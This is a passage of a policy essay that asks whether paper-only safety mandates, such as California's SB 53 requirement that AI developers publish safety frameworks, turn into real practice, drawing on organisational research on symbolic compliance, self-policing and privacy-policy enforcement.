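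### How paper policies can become real

András Tilcsik's 2010 study describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting system largely for show, while its managers went on allocating money as before. But the agency had to hire people to run the system, and the new staff believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to use the system for real decisions. A developer that hires specialists to write its safety framework could likewise end up with employees who insist on following it.

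That example covers a single agency, and formal policies often stay symbolic. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that chemical companies in Responsible Care, an industry programme that had no real penalties at the time, were reducing pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

Outside pressure seems to make organisations more likely to keep their commitments. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep it, so self-policing worked worst where it was most needed. Accountability inside the employer matters too. A 2006 study cited by Krieger and colleagues found that hiring and promotion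 goals increased the number of women and minorities in management when employers were answerable for meeting them, while diversity training and similar programmes had little effect.

A paper policy can also give officials something to enforce. American websites began posting privacy policies when no general federal privacy law required them. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misleading its users about how it used their information, and GeoCities settled. Half of internet users misunderstood this kind of document, but it gave the Commission a promise to hold the company to. SB 53 similarly made AI companies' safety frameworks, which they had published voluntarily, legally binding.

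### Which conditions hold for AI

Whether a mandate met only on paper helps depends partly on whether people can tell disclosure from approval. No California official approves a developer's framework, but it isn't clear that the public knows this. The White House Accord may add to any confusion, because the president signed it and it promises outside auditors, although no official will judge the auditors' work. Legislators could require each framework to state that no official has found it adequate. American dietary supplements carry a comparable disclaimer, but a 2015 review by Aaron Kesselheim and others found that such disclaimers don't reliably get their message across.

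The prospects for tighter rules are better. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits, and New York's new office can add requirements without another law. Legislators have also weakened some provisions, but the laws have been getting stricter overall.

Close supervision helped turn promises into practice at industrial sites, but it is available mainly in Europe. The American states receive documents but have few powers to check them outside a lawsuit. Leading developers employ people who want the promises kept, and a legal duty strengthens their position in an argument with managers. But those people can leave, as the person in charge of OpenAI's safety reports did.

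Nobody yet knows how courts will treat AI safety documents, but in California neither an audit nor a framework automatically protects a developer from injury claims. Today's laws leave other safeguards in place, so a framework that achieves nothing mostly wastes the developer's time, and the law can still improve. A mandate met only on paper would be much more likely to do net harm if it also shielded compliant developers from lawsuits or prevented states from passing stricter rules.
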